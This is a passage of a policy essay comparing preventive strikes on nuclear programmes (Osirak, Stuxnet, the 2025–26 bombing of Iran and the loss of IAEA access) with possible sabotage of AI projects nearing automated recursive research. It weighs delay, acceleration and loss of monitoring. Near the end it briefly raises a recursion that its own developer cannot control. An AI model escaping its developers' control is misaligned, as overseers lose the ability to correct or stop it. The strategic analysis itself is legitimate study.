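Tamsett makes the strongest case that the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear program. He argues that it forced Iraq from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which was harder to supply and engineer, and that enrichment then took resources from a secret plutonium reactor that Iraq might otherwise have built. Iraq did begin a secret reactor project in 1985. Reiter replies that the project began only because Osirak was gone, that it never got beyond theoretical studies, and that Iraq intended to use parts salvaged from the bombed reactor.

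Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. According to the summary of her evidence in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, the Iraqi programme was drifting in 1981 and had inconsistent political backing. Ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability.

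This account is weakest on what Saddam would have done without the raid. Ramberg cites records of private meetings between 1978 and 1981 in which Saddam repeatedly told aides that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. So he might have started a secret programme anyway once he found that the French would not let him misuse their reactor. Reiter concedes this possibility but thinks the raid probably made the programme start sooner.

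Even so, the evidence does not support the claim that Israel's strike delayed an Iraqi bomb by a decade. Nobody has shown that Osirak would have given Iraq a bomb in the 1980s while French staff worked there, and Iraq was much closer to a bomb in 1990 than in 1981. A shorter delay is possible. The BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* cites a Wilson Center estimate of three to four years.

### Other attacks on nuclear facilities

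Fuhrmann lists more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on the nuclear facilities or materials of states without nuclear weapons. They include Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway and Iraq's repeated bombing of the unfinished Iranian power station at Bushehr. States have also planned many attacks that they did not carry out. In the 1980s, Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and called it off at the last minute.

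*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) examines the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Attacks were more likely when the two states had fought each other violently, when the target was highly autocratic and when their foreign policy interests diverged. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not appear to deter attackers. Other researchers later reran the analysis of violent conflict with the original data and code and got the same result, which confirms the calculation but does not test the choice of cases.

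The finding about condemnation is an overall pattern, and Fuhrmann's own examples include exceptions. Indian officials feared that the world would condemn an attack on Kahuta, and President Bush refused to bomb the Syrian reactor in 2007 partly because he expected "severe blowback". If the pattern holds for AI, a government that felt threatened enough by a rival's project might attack despite the risk of retaliation, so warnings of retaliation would protect the project less than its owners hoped.

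Fuhrmann and Kreps also examined the consequences of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme somewhat. The wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The attacks that caused delay came well before a bomb was imminent, when an attacker has the weakest legal case and can expect the most censure.

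Reiter reached a harsher conclusion in a longer study, finding that preventive attacks generally fail to delay nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes and that diplomacy has had moderate success. Such judgements depend heavily on how each author classifies a few cases. Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center brief counts only three deliberate, targeted attacks on nuclear infrastructure, in Norway, Iraq and Syria, and lists the sites bombed during the Iran–Iraq War and the 1991 Gulf War separately.

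Her brief suggests that the result depends on how advanced the target's program is. A state at the beginning may decide that rebuilding costs too much, or may find no supplier. A state partway there may give up or become more determined. One that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly and now has a stronger motive to finish. She offers this as a hypothesis, and Iraq doesn't fit it neatly, because it depended on a foreign supplier, lost it and went ahead on its own.

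### Stuxnet and later sabotage at Natanz

Covert sabotage may achieve some of the delay of an airstrike without the condemnation. Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm in 2010, after it had damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it. The worm is not known to have killed anyone. Iran had produced only low-enriched uranium when the damage occurred, so it was still well short of the thresholds that governments later argued about.

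Over the winter of 2009–10, Iran replaced about 1,000 of the roughly 8,700 centrifuges installed at Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security linked the losses to Stuxnet, though first-generation machines also often broke down without sabotage. IAEA counts of the centrifuges enriching uranium fell from about 4,900 in May 2009 to about 3,800 in January 2010, then returned to about 4,800 in November 2010. The plant stopped for several days that month.

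Natanz produced more low-enriched uranium per month in 2010 than in 2009 even though the number of working centrifuges fell, apparently because those still running worked more efficiently. Stuxnet therefore slowed the plant's expansion for about a year without reducing its yearly production.

Assessments of the worm's effect vary widely. American officials told the New York Times that the operation had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ramberg thought cyberattacks on the centrifuges had delayed Iran by only months. Ivanka Barzashka, who examined the IAEA data, argued in 2013 that the evidence of serious harm was inconclusive and that Iran may have benefited on balance, because it learned to run its plant better. These assessments differ mainly over how fast Iran would have expanded without the worm, which nobody can measure. By comparison, the JCPOA later took more than 13,000 centrifuges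 out of service, and inspectors could confirm it.

Later covert attacks had clearer political effects. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led Iran's former weapons programme. Within days Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20% and, unless sanctions were lifted, an end to the additional inspections. Iran had done both by February 2021. That April an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and Iran blamed Israel. Intelligence officials estimated that production would take at least nine months to recover. Iran began enriching to 60% within the week, and President Hassan Rouhani presented the decision as a response to the sabotage.

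Iran had other motives for both steps. It wanted relief from American sanctions, and in April 2021 it was negotiating over the JCPOA. Some members of parliament had prepared the law before Fakhrizadeh died. But the attacks gave supporters of escalation a timely argument, and the attacker lost more than it gained. Iran could repair the machines, and the uranium it enriched to 60% needed very little further work to reach weapons grade. Inspectors also lost access that they did not regain.

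### An early attack on an AI project

An early attack on an AI developer could delay it, speed it up or make it harder to watch, and these effects can occur together. The balance between delay and acceleration is simple arithmetic. Suppose a project would reach recursion in R years if nobody interfered. An attack costs it D years and afterwards makes it work k times as fast, because a government adds money, chips and staff. The attack gains time only if

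D > R × (1 − 1/k).

An attack that delays a project two years from recursion by four months gains nothing if the project then runs 1.2 times as fast. At 1.5 times, recursion arrives four months earlier than it would have without the attack. These numbers are illustrative, but an attack's effect depends heavily on how hard the target was already working. Iraq's programme was drifting in 1981, so it had a lot of room to speed up. A developer that already uses every chip and researcher it can get has less room, unless its government can merge it with its competitors.

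American AI research is spread across several companies that compete for chips and staff. If a foreign government sabotaged one, Washington might pool their computing power in a state project under military security. Such a merger would be the most likely AI equivalent of Saddam's secret programme. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a government "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because rivals would see it as a bid for dominance, so an early attack could produce the kind of project MAIM is supposed to discourage.

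Sabotage that pushed AI development into a state project would also deprive outsiders of much of the information they now have. Iraq's later plants had neither the French technicians nor the regular inspections that Osirak had. Anthropic has published automation figures and admitted evaluators, but a state project would have little reason to do so. A government considering sabotage should weigh the loss of this information, since it would need it to judge whether the developer had reached the threshold.

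There are reasons to expect a different result with AI. An AI company answers to investors and customers, and repeated failures might persuade it that fully automated research was not worth the trouble. Covert sabotage might also look like an ordinary fault, in which case governments would have no reason to nationalise the research. Saddam wanted a weapon to use against an enemy, while most of today's AI developers want a product, and their governments have so far largely left the research to them.

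American export controls offer some evidence about the effects of early action, though they are much milder than sabotage. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. China responded with more state money, including a third round of its national chip fund worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. Chinese developers still released models publicly, including DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek's founder had said the previous year that the shortage of advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. The controls therefore brought more state support and some delay without more secrecy. Physical or cyber attacks could easily have a different effect, because export controls gave Chinese companies no reason to hide where their datacentres were.

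Better evidence would come from how governments and developers behave after a serious security breach, especially one they blame on a foreign state. If the developer publishes less afterwards, or its government takes over part of the work, Osirak becomes a more useful guide. Governments' emergency plans would also show whether, and how quickly, officials could requisition chips or combine companies. Tabletop exercises could test responses to an attack if the organisers recorded whether each team expanded or concealed its project, as well as whether it retaliated.

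## Acting at the threshold: the strikes on Iran since June 2025

Israel bombed Osirak before the reactor had made any plutonium. By the time Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, Iran's breakout time had fallen to under a week. Inspectors were still visiting Iran's enrichment plants that week, so outsiders knew far more about its program than they have since, and far more than they had known about Al Kibar.

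### The position in early June 2025

Iran held 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% in mid-May 2025, about 50% more than in February, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), issued on 31 May. Growth had sped up in December 2024, when Iran began feeding two groups of centrifuges at Fordow with uranium enriched to 20% instead of 5%. Fordow then made more than 34 kg a month, and together with a smaller line at Natanz it was adding nearly one significant quantity a month. By 13 June the stock had reached an estimated 440.9 kg.

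Iran did not have enough feed to sustain that pace. Its stock of 20% uranium fell from 607 kg in February to 184 kg on 13 June, and at that rate it would have run out in early August. Iran would then have had to return to the slower method or make more 20% uranium. On 12 June it told the IAEA that it intended to make more, in another part of Fordow.

Inspectors knew all this because they were in the plants almost daily. They had last visited Fordow on 10 June and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June. They knew much less about Iran's centrifuges, because Iran had closed its centrifuge workshops to them in February 2021 and removed their monitoring equipment in June 2022. Iran had installed more than 20,000 machines in its declared plants, but the IAEA did not know how many others Iran had built.

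The measurements did not settle what Iran intended. A second IAEA report at the end of May concluded that Iran had run a secret, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s and had never accounted for all the material. But the report found "no credible indications" that such a programme was still going on, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. In March 2025, American intelligence judged that Iran was not building a weapon, but Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, warned that open discussion of nuclear weapons had increased inside the regime, as Jewish Insider's *Gabbard* (2025) reported.

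On 12 June the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). The finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material at several undeclared places (IAEA, 2026). The Board did not accuse Iran of rushing to build a bomb. Iran argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid enrichment to 60%, and that the IAEA was monitoring all of it.

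The Arms Control Association had warned that a censure in the middle of American–Iranian talks would probably lead Iran to expand its programme. Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day of the censure and told the IAEA that it would install faster centrifuges at Fordow. Inspectors had arranged to visit the Isfahan plant on 13 June, but Israel attacked before the visit took place.

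### Which threshold triggered the attack

Netanyahu said in an address that morning that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs and had recently taken "unprecedented steps to weaponize" it (text in *The Jerusalem Post*). He estimated that Iran needed between a few months and a year to produce a weapon. Israel's ambassador Daniel Meron told the Conference on Disarmament that the programme was "an existential and imminent threat" (*Statement by Ambassador Daniel Meron*).

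| Possible threshold | Position on 12 June 2025 | Does it explain the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment to 90% | Iran had declared nothing above 60% | No |
| One bomb's worth of 20% uranium, the line of 2012 | Iran had passed it years before | No |
| Breakout time of about a week | American officials had reported it since 2022 | Hardly |
| No enrichment at all, the American demand | Iran had refused, and talks continued | Partly |
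| President Trump's deadline of 60 days for a deal | It expired that day | Yes, but no one had tied a specific act to it |
| Non-compliance with safeguards | The Board voted that day | It offered a justification, but Israel had prepared for months |
| Work on a weapon | Israel alleged it; the IAEA and American agencies had not found it | Yes, if Israel was right |

Only the last row would make the strike a response to a new Iranian action that endangered Israel. Outsiders are least able to check that row because it rests on intelligence that Israel has not published in full. The American agencies knew many of the same facts and reached a different conclusion.

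The timing fits a threshold of lost opportunity at least as well. Netanyahu later said he had ordered preparations for the attack in November 2024. Israeli aircraft had destroyed much of Iran's air defence the month before, and Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed partly to deter such an attack, had just lost a war with Israel. But Iran could rebuild its defences and was moving more of its programme underground. On this reading, Israel attacked when its chances were best, and the amount of uranium made the attack easier to justify.

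No government had published a line that Iran had respected until June 2025 and then crossed. An Iranian official with access to every IAEA report could not have calculated when to expect an attack, whereas in 2012 one could have.

### Twelve days of bombing

Israel hit the enrichment plants at Natanz, several plants at Isfahan that convert uranium and make fuel, and the unfinished heavy-water reactor near Arak. It also bombed centrifuge workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. It lacked bombs heavy enough to reach the halls at Fordow.

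The United States joined the strikes on 22 June. Its B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 13.6-tonne bombs, twelve on Fordow and two on Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. A ceasefire took effect on 24 June. Iranian authorities counted more than 1,000 dead, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel.

The IAEA had to judge the damage from commercial satellite images. The September edition of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the strikes directly hit the underground halls at Natanz and destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant. At Fordow, where little was visible from above, the agency expected "very significant damage". At Isfahan, the strikes damaged or destroyed the conversion plant's line for making uranium metal. That line may have mattered more than its size suggests, because a bomb's core is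 made of metal and the uranium in Iran's cylinders was a gas. In May, inspectors had found the equipment ready to operate, though Iran had put no uranium through it.

In his 24 June statement, *Historic Victory Achieved in 12 Days of Operation Rising Lion*, Netanyahu (2025) claimed that Israel had removed the threat of nuclear annihilation. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme.

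### Months or years

Officials who had seen much the same evidence gave very different figures for the delay.

| Who | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked preliminary report | 24 June 2025 | A few months |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June 2025 | Many years |
| John Ratcliffe, director of the CIA | 25 June 2025 | Years to rebuild the key sites |
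| Rafael Grossi, director general of the IAEA | Late June 2025 | Some centrifuges enriching again within months |
| Pentagon spokesman | 2 July 2025 | One to two years |
| Tulsi Gabbard, for the US intelligence agencies | March 2026 | Enrichment programme obliterated, with no effort to rebuild it |
| Ellie Geranmayeh, European Council on Foreign Relations | August 2026 | Capability "largely still there" |

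Some of the spread in the estimates reflects politics and haste. The Defense Intelligence Agency wrote its low-confidence report within days of the strikes, and the governments that had ordered the bombing had reason to call it a success. But the estimates also measured different things. Ratcliffe meant rebuilding whole plants and Grossi meant getting a few groups of centrifuges running, so both could be right. Gabbard described the plants, while Geranmayeh, quoted in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), was speaking after the second campaign, when Iran still had its uranium and expertise.

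Which of these measures matters depends on Iran's uranium stock. Going from 60% to weapons grade takes so little separative work that a state with such a stock could do it in a small room, with some surviving centrifuges and access to the cylinders, rather than in a plant the size of Natanz. An estimate of several years to rebuild Natanz is therefore a poor guide to how soon Iran could make material for a bomb.

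### Where the uranium went

On the first day of the attack, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the IAEA that Iran would take special measures to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer. Iran has declared no transfers and has sent no accounts of its material since, so inspectors cannot tell whether it moved any cylinders.

Most of the 60% uranium probably remains where the IAEA last placed it. Ynet cites an assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security that 265 to 287 kg may be buried at Isfahan and as much as 80 kg at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. The IAEA believes more than 200 kg is at one site. The uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which a small crew could move without heavy equipment. American intelligence agencies reportedly think Iran can still reach the Isfahan stock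 through a narrow opening, and they keep the site under constant watch.

The new plant at Isfahan, which no inspector has seen, is a larger gap. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that diplomats suspect it lies in the tunnels where Iran stored its 60% uranium, and that satellites have recorded vehicles moving near the tunnels. The IAEA does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains any nuclear material. If Iran equipped the plant before the bombing, its uranium and surviving centrifuges might be in the same tunnels.

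Murphy's report also includes a January 2026 satellite image of a new roof over a destroyed building at Natanz. The roof may cover salvage work, rebuilding or nothing of interest. Analysts had the same problem with the walls at Al Kibar until someone supplied photographs of the inside.

### How the inspectors lost access

The IAEA stopped its work in Iran when the bombing began, and by the end of June it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Inspectors have since seen only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5% and has little to do with the dispute.

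Two attempts to restore inspectors' access failed. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on a procedure for returning to the bombed sites, but Iran cancelled it in November after the Board passed a resolution urging it to account for its uranium (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). In June 2026, after a second and much longer war, Iran and the United States signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the fighting (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). Grossi said his inspectors would return under the memorandum, but Iran said they could return only after a final agreement (AP, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026), which the two countries have not reached.

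Iran gives a reason besides anger about the bombing for refusing visits to its damaged plants. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, suggested that the requests might be meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, as Stephen N R reports. This suspicion suits Iran, but it is not foolish, because the United States and Israel could use a report that the halls at Fordow were intact, or that a certain tunnel still held 200 kg of uranium, to choose what to bomb next.

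### The second campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, and other senior officials. The strikes targeted Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defences, missile and drone sites and airfields, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, and Ynet reports further strikes on the main nuclear sites. Trump has long insisted that the war's purpose was to keep Iran from building a bomb.

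The American agencies' own findings did not fit that purpose well. In March Gabbard confirmed to the Senate Intelligence Committee that the 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had not since tried to rebuild its capacity (Zeale). She had left this finding out of her spoken remarks, saying she had run short of time. Asianet Newsable contrasts the finding with Trump's claim of an imminent threat. Ratcliffe maintained that Iran had not given up its nuclear ambitions, as Fox News' *Gabbard defers to Trump on 'imminent threat'* reports. He and Gabbard did not contradict each other, since a government can have an ambition without acting on it, but neither described Iran crossing a line.

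Killing Khamenei also removed one of the few stable guides to Iran's intentions. American analysts had based their judgement partly on his suspension of the weapons programme in 2003. His successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, has no comparable record. He might keep the ban, but he might also reasonably conclude that it did not protect his predecessor.

Three months into the war, the IAEA's first report since it began made no major changes to the agency's assessment, according to Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change*. The agency could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, or say whether Iran had stopped enriching (AP's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026)).

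### From September to December 2026

On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to three (Russia, China and Niger), with eight abstentions. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* notes that Russia and China can veto any Council action. After the previous referral, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt enrichment-related work and then imposed sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) predicts that this sequence will not be repeated. Later that month, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said Iran would accept verification as part of a wider agreement.

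American demands have become less definite since May 2025, when the United States insisted on no enrichment at all. In October 2026 Vice President JD Vance told Reuters that Iran had to make a "meaningful" reduction in its enrichment capacity, and Murphy could not establish exactly what Vance meant. On 12 November Trump suggested that there was no need for a deal.

The next day Grossi reported that the IAEA was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared nuclear material. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* adds that, besides the 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, the IAEA cannot locate 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Iran told the agency that it would not discuss inspections while the United States threatened its nuclear sites. It also complained that an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme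 could turn inspectors into spies.

Larijani made his remark about enriching to 90% for propulsion systems two days after this report, while rejecting demands that Iran hand over its uranium enriched to 60%. American and Iranian forces were still exchanging fire that week, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). The inspectors were still waiting for access at the start of December.

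### Why nobody can calculate breakout time any more

A breakout estimate is extremely sensitive to the size of the uranium stock and the number of centrifuges, and both are now unknown for Iran.

Suppose Iran saved one cascade, a linked group of 174 IR-6 centrifuges, each doing 5 SWU a year. Iran had 125 cascades of various types before the attack, so it would have lost more than 99% of them. The table gives the time needed to produce one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium with one surviving cascade or ten. The times are calculated from the separative-work formula and leave out the time needed to set up the machines.

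| Uranium that Iran can reach | Work needed | One cascade | Ten cascades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its 60% stock | 62 SWU | 26 days | 3 days |
| Only its stock at up to 5% | 830 SWU | 11 months | 5 weeks |
| Only natural uranium | 4,700 SWU | 5½ years | 6½ months |

The plausible range runs from three days to more than five years, with no upper limit if no centrifuges survived. The public record doesn't show which row and column to choose, so any breakout time quoted for Iran today depends mostly on an assumption about tunnels.

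Renewed access would narrow the range but not fully restore the old precision. Inspectors rely on what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken chain of seals, cameras and visits that lets them carry a verified inventory forward from month to month. Once the chain breaks, they have to measure everything again. In Iran, some of the uranium may have leaked from crushed cylinders or lie under rubble that nobody can safely clear. If inspectors recovered 90% of the uranium enriched to 60%, the missing tenth would contain about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than a significant quantity. Even if Iran truthfully said that the bombs had destroyed it, no one could prove that.

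The uncertainty also grows with time. By December 2026 the IAEA had not verified Iran's highly enriched uranium for almost 18 months. In a report for its November 2025 Board meeting, the agency warned that the longer the gap lasts, the less likely it is that inspectors can ever give assurance about the material (IAEA (2025)).

### Whether force worked

The case for the strikes begins with Iran's production of 60% enriched uranium. Iran was making nearly a bomb's worth a month before the strikes, and there is no evidence that it has made any since. At its June 2025 pace, it would have had more than a tonne by November 2026, enough for about 25 weapons by the IAEA's measure. That is an upper bound, because Iran was running short of the 20% enriched uranium it used as feed and a deal might have limited production. Iran also lost workshops, specialists and probably the equipment for making uranium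 metal. There is no verified sign that it has used the absence of inspectors to move towards a weapon.

Supporters can also question how much the lost knowledge was worth, because inspectors had very accurately recorded the growth of the 60% stock for four years and no government had used their figures to stop it.

This is the strongest argument for the attack, but it is weaker than it seems. The information was useful because it showed that Iran had not started a breakout. Every month that inspectors found the cylinders in place, Israel and the United States could wait and negotiate. Further growth in the stock also mattered less and less, since a state with uranium for 25 bombs is not much more dangerous than one with uranium for ten. But a government that cannot find the first ten bombs' worth can no longer tell whether a breakout has begun.

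The bombing destroyed things Iran could eventually replace but left most of what it needed to build a bomb quickly. The United States and Israel would have achieved more by destroying or seizing the uranium. They had known its location unusually well for a nuclear stock outside their control, but within two weeks they no longer knew where it was.

The second war is further evidence that the first had not settled the matter. Eight months after Netanyahu announced that Israel had removed the threat, Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again over the same programme. They were stronger relative to Iran than in the first war but had less information. They may still know more than the public does, because Israel's intelligence service has penetrated Iran deeply and American satellites watch Isfahan constantly. If so, the loss of information most affects other governments, which had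 relied on the IAEA and now have to decide whether to believe the states doing the bombing.

The evidence suggests that force delayed Iran's ability to produce highly enriched uranium on a large scale and made a small, secret breakout harder to detect. It does not show that waiting would have been safer, because Iran might have broken out while its enemies were distracted, or kept expanding underground until no bomb could reach its plants.

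### What happened to a state below the line

Iran's experience gives little support to the idea that a state will be safe if it doesn't cross a red line. Israel attacked in June 2025 while Iran was negotiating and letting inspectors into its enrichment plants. According to American intelligence, Iran was not building a weapon at the time, and it did not try to rebuild its enrichment capacity before the United States and Israel attacked the country again.

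Defenders of the strikes reply that Iran was not a compliant state. It had no convincing civil use for uranium enriched to 60%, had stonewalled the IAEA for years over undeclared sites, and refused after June 2025 to say where its stock was. They are right, so the case is a poor test of what happens to a state that does everything asked of it. It better illustrates what happens when the governments making a threat have several red lines between them and have not said which one counts. Iran could have met the American demand only by giving up enrichment altogether, and it could not be sure that this would satisfy Israel.

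Suppose that a country let outside evaluators into its AI laboratories, published the share of research its AI systems did, and kept people in charge of the work. If a rival sabotaged its datacentres anyway, because the trend looked bad or the moment was favourable, other developers and governments would learn that openness had given the attacker its justification. Iran, Russia and China already make this accusation about nuclear inspections. In a joint statement of November 2026, they made an end to attacks and threats a condition of full inspections. Hezbollah's television channel, Al-Manar, carried the statement in *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'*.

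An AI developer would also be more tempted than Iran to finish quickly. Iran would have needed months to turn its uranium into a usable weapon, and its enemies could have bombed it throughout. At the base-case pace, a developer that expected sabotage whatever it did could make a year's progress in five weeks. A recursion line would therefore need a clearer promise than Iran ever received. The promise would have to list the permitted work, name a body that both sides trust to verify compliance, and rule out attacks while that body has access.

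### What a strike does to the next decision

A government that sabotages an AI project will probably have to decide later whether to do it again. It will need to know how much damage it did, what the developer has rebuilt and how close the project is to recursion. In Iran's case, the equivalent questions became harder to answer once the bombing started.

An attack that delays a recursion may also shorten the warning time. In the base case, outsiders take one month to detect a recursion that will make five years' worth of progress, which leaves them five months to act. If an attack delays the start by a year, but the developer responds by moving its work and closing its laboratories to evaluators, detection might take five months. The attacker would then have gained a year before the recursion starts, but would have only one month to act after detecting it. Whether this leaves the attacker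 better off depends on how it uses the year. Negotiating inspections may make the delay worthwhile, though Iran's behaviour suggests that inspections are harder to obtain after an attack.

An inventory of AI models would be harder to reconstruct than one of uranium. However chaotic the situation at Isfahan is, the IAEA knows that there was no more than 440.9 kg of 60% enriched uranium to find, apart from anything Iran has made since. A developer can copy a trained model before or after an attack, so inspectors who found one copy could not conclude that there were no others.

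Before sabotaging a project, a government could list which of its sources of information about the project would probably survive the attack. If those sources could not reveal a restart, the government would have to either attack repeatedly on suspicion or accept not knowing whether the project had resumed.

Governments could also try to protect inspections, for instance by agreeing that no party may attack a site while inspectors have full access to it. The nuclear field already has something similar. The IAEA's General Conference declared in 1985 and 1990 that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the principles of the UN Charter. Grossi cited those resolutions on the morning of 13 June 2025, three days after inspectors had been inside Fordow.

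## Applying the precedents to an AI project: what an attack destroys and who can strike back

The bombing of Iran in 2025 wrecked most of its enrichment plants, but Iran kept its engineers' knowledge and probably much of its uranium. An AI project could lose its buildings and still keep more of what it needs to start again than Iran did. The United States and China, the two countries most likely to attempt AI recursion, have nuclear weapons, unlike Iraq, Syria and Iran.

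### What survives an attack

A kilogram of enriched uranium can be in only one place, and a state that loses it has to do the separative work again. An AI model's weights are numbers that a developer can copy in minutes or hours. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable disk. Developers also save copies during training, so that a crash erases only hours of work.

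| Part of an AI project | Nearest nuclear counterpart | What an attack could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Centrifuges | Destroy them; the developer must buy more or take them from other uses |
| Buildings and power supply | Enrichment halls, a reactor | Destroy them; rebuilding takes months or years |
| Model weights | Enriched uranium | Nothing lasting if one copy survives elsewhere |
| Algorithms and code | Centrifuge designs | Very little |
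| Researchers | Nuclear scientists | Kill people, but not AI researchers that exist as copied weights |

The last row matters most once a recursion has begun. Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, and Iran cannot quickly train others with the same experience. At a fully automated project, most of the researchers would be copies of a model, and the project could replace all of them from any surviving copy.

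Model weights are useless without chips, however, and the case for sabotage depends on attacking the hardware. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in datacentres that are hard to bury, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting against these threats would take time and effort that a developer also needs to keep up with its competitors.

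Destroying chips in an attack would slow a recursion as much as losing the same number to a treaty limit, and the size of that slowdown is uncertain. Suppose an attack destroys 80% of the chips behind a recursion running at the base-case pace. If the pace is proportional to the number of chips, a year's worth of progress would take six months instead of 37 days. If the pace is proportional to the square root of that number, the same progress would take 82 days.

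Even that assumes the developer can use only what it has left. Suppose instead that a country has five AI developers of equal size and a rival destroys every chip belonging to one of them. The government could restore that developer to full size by giving it a quarter of the chips held by each of the other four. An attacker that expects this has to target the country's whole stock of AI chips, which is far larger than one project's.

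Wildeford and Delaney note that a developer can rebuild a datacentre or move its training to another one. Rebuilding can be quick. In 2024 xAI said it had set up a cluster of 100,000 chips in an old factory in Memphis in 122 days. After a large attack, a developer would more likely run short of chips than of buildings, since Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips.

According to one published model, even extensive attacks on computing power would delay a country's progress towards superintelligence by roughly one to five years, and a government could offset much of the loss by nationalising the surviving chips. The Pentagon claimed a delay near the lower end of that range for the strikes on Iran. A few years would be valuable if governments used them to agree on limits, but they would be a small gain from an attack that started a war.

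### Spreading out or staying exposed

A state that fears attack can scatter its datacentres, or put them underground as Iran did with its enrichment plant at Fordow. Wildeford and Delaney expect distributed computing and decentralised training to make AI less and less dependent on particular buildings. Dispersal makes training less efficient, because chips that train one model together exchange data constantly and work best side by side. But a recursion would also involve thousands of AI researchers running separate experiments, and a developer could divide those experiments among many sites more easily than one large training run.

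As part of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja propose that developers avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a state hardened its project anyway and refused to negotiate, they write, others would have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. An unsigned comment defending MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states might even agree to keep their computing power concentrated, so that each could still stop the other.

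Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, take the opposite view. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when neither superpower could disarm the other with a first strike because each kept a retaliatory force that would survive it. MAIM instead depends on readiness to strike first. He recommends that the United States conceal, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure and build in spare capacity, and that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI work. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also propose a more resilient AI industry as a way to deter conflict.

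The superpowers hid their missiles and submarines and, under a 1972 treaty, agreed to leave their cities mostly undefended against each other's missiles. This precedent doesn't settle whether an AI project should be hidden or exposed, because that depends on whether the project is more like the weapons or the cities. Leaving it exposed invites attack if the country needs it to defend itself, but protecting it frightens other countries if it is a bid to dominate them.

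By burying centrifuges at Fordow, Iran gave Israel a reason to attack sooner. A state that began moving its AI work into bunkers might likewise provoke an attack before it had finished. It would be safest to build resilience before anyone considered an attack, and there may be little time to do so.

Resilience also offers no protection against a recursion that its own developer cannot control. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even a state's allies would have reason for alarm if it attempted one. An industry that outsiders cannot shut down is reassuring only while the people inside it can still do so. Mazarr includes work on alignment and control in his idea of resilience, but he predicts that superintelligence will arrive through many small, uneven steps, which would leave time to notice trouble. That prediction would be most likely to fail if a recursion ran at ten times the ordinary pace.

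### The Chinese and North Korean programmes

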